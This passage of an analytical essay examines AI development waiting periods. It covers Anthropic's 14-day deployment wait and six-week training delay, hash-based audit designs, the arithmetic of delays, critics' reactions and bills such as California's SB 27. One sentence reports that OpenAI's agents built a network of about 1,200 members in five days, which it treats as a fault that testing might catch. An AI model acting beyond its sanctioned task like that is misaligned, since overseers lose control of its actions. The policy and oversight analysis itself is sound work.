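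Anthropic probably did not invent the delay, since it is now a listed company and investors could sue over a false statement. It is harder to establish whether the delay slowed its work. If the chips or the data would not have been ready until January anyway, it did not. An evaluator could settle this by comparing the company's plans from before the decision with what it did afterwards.

Amodei writes that since September, Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, which suggests it has gone further than METR's home page indicates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company agreed in October to an independent assessment of its models and safety practices by METR. These evaluators could check nearly everything in the table if they have access to the relevant records, but the public will benefit only if they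 are allowed to publish what they find.

### How an auditor could check a waiting period

Anthropic's promise covers "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars only research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Staff could presumably use the new model for safety research or ordinary software work during the 14 days. Anthropic would decide which models and research the promise covers, so it could call a much stronger model a minor update and skip the delay without technically breaking the promise.

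*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 11 November, proposes a more precise design. The developer would regularly save copies of a model during training and send an auditor a hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from the exact weights, so changing even one weight would change it. Staff could use a saved copy only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after the auditor received its hash. The wait would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90.

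A developer may keep training a model, but the new version gets a new hash and a new wait, which helps with the objection that nobody can say when training ends. The rule would cover a whole family of models as soon as any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

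A hash proves which weights existed on a certain date, but to check that nobody used them, the auditor would also need tamper-resistant records of what ran on the company's chips. Someone would still have to judge whether one model is "substantially" more capable than another, although a combined score like the Epoch Capabilities Index could make that judgement less arbitrary.

### What a waiting period costs

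Researchers can keep working with the previous model during a waiting period, so a 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, the research a company completes during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The wait therefore sets the company back by *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

| Length of the wait | Delay if *s* = 1.2 | Delay if *s* = 2 | Delay if *s* = 5 |
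|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days | 11.2 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days | 72 days |

For today's models, *s* is probably closer to 1.2 than to 2. METR's central estimates imply that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. If four successive models had contributed equally to that speedup, each would have made research about 1.14 times as fast. On this estimate, Anthropic's 14-day wait would set its research back about two days per model.

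The formula assumes that the new model would have been useful from the first day. The loss from waiting is smaller if engineers normally need a week to start using a new model, or if researchers spend the wait on tasks that the new model would not have helped with much.

The formula also applies only if each wait ends before the next model is ready. Six waits then cause six times as much delay as one. But Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November. Under a 90-day rule, the September model would have been ready while the August model was still waiting, leaving researchers two generations behind. If each model makes research 1.2 times as fast, they would have worked at about 69% of full speed, compared with 83% if they were one generation behind.

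A waiting period therefore holds back more progress as AI development speeds up. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If every new model must wait *w* days before it can help build a successor, the cycle of AI improving AI can repeat at most 365/*w* times a year. A 90-day wait allows about four cycles, a 60-day wait about six and a 14-day wait about 26. The longer waits would slow an intelligence explosion in which each cycle took a few weeks, but Anthropic's 14 days would hardly affect it.

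More detailed models give larger delays than the formula does for a single wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development might accelerate. It finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These delays are longer than the waits because the wait applies to one AI model after another. With *s* = 2, a delay of 37 days corresponds to about five 14-day waits.

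Lifland's estimates are similar. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. He generously assumes that the rule would apply to every small improvement in a model, and he stresses that the figures are uncertain.

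### Whether six weeks and 14 days are token measures

Lifland estimates that the six-week delay, which Amodei considers "very substantial", would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly understates the effect. If the next AI model arrived 42 days late and would have made research 1.2 times as fast, the formula above gives a delay of seven days. Researchers can probably recover some of those days by using the extra weeks to find better training methods before the run begins.

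Both descriptions can be accurate. If customers get the next model six weeks late, Anthropic could lose sales to a rival that is only a few months behind. But Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research, so dangerous capabilities are delayed much less than one might expect from the company's sacrifice.

The mathematician Olle Häggström made the harshest criticism of the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposal to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude separate us from catastrophe, the waits will delay it by 6 × 14 = 84 days.

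Even this figure overstates the time gained unless the waits begin to overlap, because Häggström assumes that research makes no progress while a new model waits. By the formula, six waits would gain 14 days with *s* = 1.2 and 42 days with *s* = 2. So critics who call the 14-day wait token are right that it gains little time. The legal version would be much more useful, but Gould and Bostock point out that it still wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

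The wait could also expose dangerous behaviour before a new model starts work on its successors, if Anthropic uses the time to test the model. In July, OpenAI's agents built a network of about 1,200 members in five days, so a realistic two-week test might catch a similar fault, though slower problems could still go unnoticed. Trying the wait would also show whether a company can keep its best model out of its own research, and Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice.

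Anthropic did not adopt the 60-day wait that Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes this to pressure from investors and competitors. On the figures above, a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back about 10 days per model, compared with two or three days in total for the pretraining delay. If Anthropic released four such models a year and its rivals did not wait, it would lose about 40 days a year, a large part of a lead of a few months. This is the competitive pressure Amodei describes, and it explains why he wants a law, but the comparison also shows how little Anthropic has been willing to give up alone.

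### Reactions to the essay

Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop unconditionally, because anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so. He sides with those who want the leading companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position known as SURA. The blogger Scott Alexander had recently argued against SURA, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had replied to him.

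If Anthropic stopped and its nearest rival were three months behind, the rival would catch up in about three months. That delay is much longer than the 14-day waits would currently produce, but stopping would also end Anthropic's influence over how the most advanced models are built. The case for stopping therefore depends mainly on the hope that such a dramatic step would persuade governments or rivals to act.

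Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. In his 6 December post, Amodei supported a pause only if China joined it. Pausing first, as Lifland proposes, would give Beijing a much clearer signal, but the United States would lose part of its lead before it knew whether the signal had worked.

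Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and state laws but rejects his premise that competent management and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. He also questions the "Race to the Top", Amodei's theory that good practices at Anthropic spread to its rivals. For example, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. But Amodei concedes that the theory works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

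Conservative writers were mostly suspicious for other reasons. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the proposed rules. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026), in National Review, said Amodei's proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That overlooks OpenAI, which publicly called for limits of its own on the same day.

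Investors did not seem worried about the six-week delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day. The shares had fallen below their offer price the week before, so the rise may have had other causes, but critics who call the warnings marketing can still point to it.

### What the other companies have done

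Other companies' behaviour is a good test of the Race to the Top. OpenAI had already matched Anthropic's promise to host evaluators. In September, Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that on another occasion he explained to employees three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that the company would find out how hard it would be to get all frontier developers to agree.

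*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems become, with safeguards in place before each step up. This proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle and could eventually restrict development far more than a 14-day wait. But it is still a proposal, whereas Anthropic has postponed a specific training run. OpenAI's clearest comparable step is still the training pause in July, which followed a security incident.

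There is less evidence that other companies have acted. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the abilities of its Gemini models. A company can use AI to improve its models and still support a limit on the practice, but Hassabis had not committed Google to a limit when he welcomed the September essay. Musk had endorsed that essay without promising anything on behalf of SpaceXAI. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement, which contained no request for any company to slow down.

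Neither Ortutay nor The Straits Times mentions a comparable delay at any of these three companies. Both articles are about Anthropic, and companies do not announce every training decision, so this is only weak evidence that the others have not delayed. But an unannounced delay cannot reassure rivals. So far, the Race to the Top has led more companies to promise evaluators than to adopt delays.

### Bills in Congress and California

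Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Amodei's five principles were still an outline in early December and that AI legislation in Congress had largely stalled. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a law, but Trump could veto it. Under the Senate's usual rules, Democrats would also need some Republican votes to bring most bills to a final vote.

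The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce their ban on superintelligence, and senators would have to start again on the draft that would let the government block unsafe models. The new majority could take up Amodei's outline instead, but someone would first have to turn it into a bill.

Mowshowitz lists three existing bills that Amodei supports: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. All three concern American export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment. They could slow China and so give American companies more room to slow down, but they would not themselves slow any American developer.

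Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December after private briefings with two House committees. He and Amodei had disagreed about China and open-source AI all year.

California may act sooner. On 8 December State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would create a legal waiting period from 1 April 2027. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers would have to wait a set time after a frontier model's weights last changed before using it to automate frontier AI research. In the meantime, they could train it further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security.

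The bill would also cap the share of compute that these developers may spend on such research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill could meaningfully slow AI development. They advised one of its co-sponsors, so they are not neutral.

The waiting period would restart whenever the weights change, so a company could not avoid it by calling a stronger model a small update. But a company that retrained a model to fix a safety flaw would also have to wait again, which could discourage such fixes unless the law exempted them.

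SB 27 would also make the dispute over state laws more consequential. A federal law that overrode state AI rules could cancel California's waiting period before it had any effect. If federal law instead set only a minimum standard, as Amodei wants, California could keep its own rule, and Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, might have to wait much longer than 14 days.
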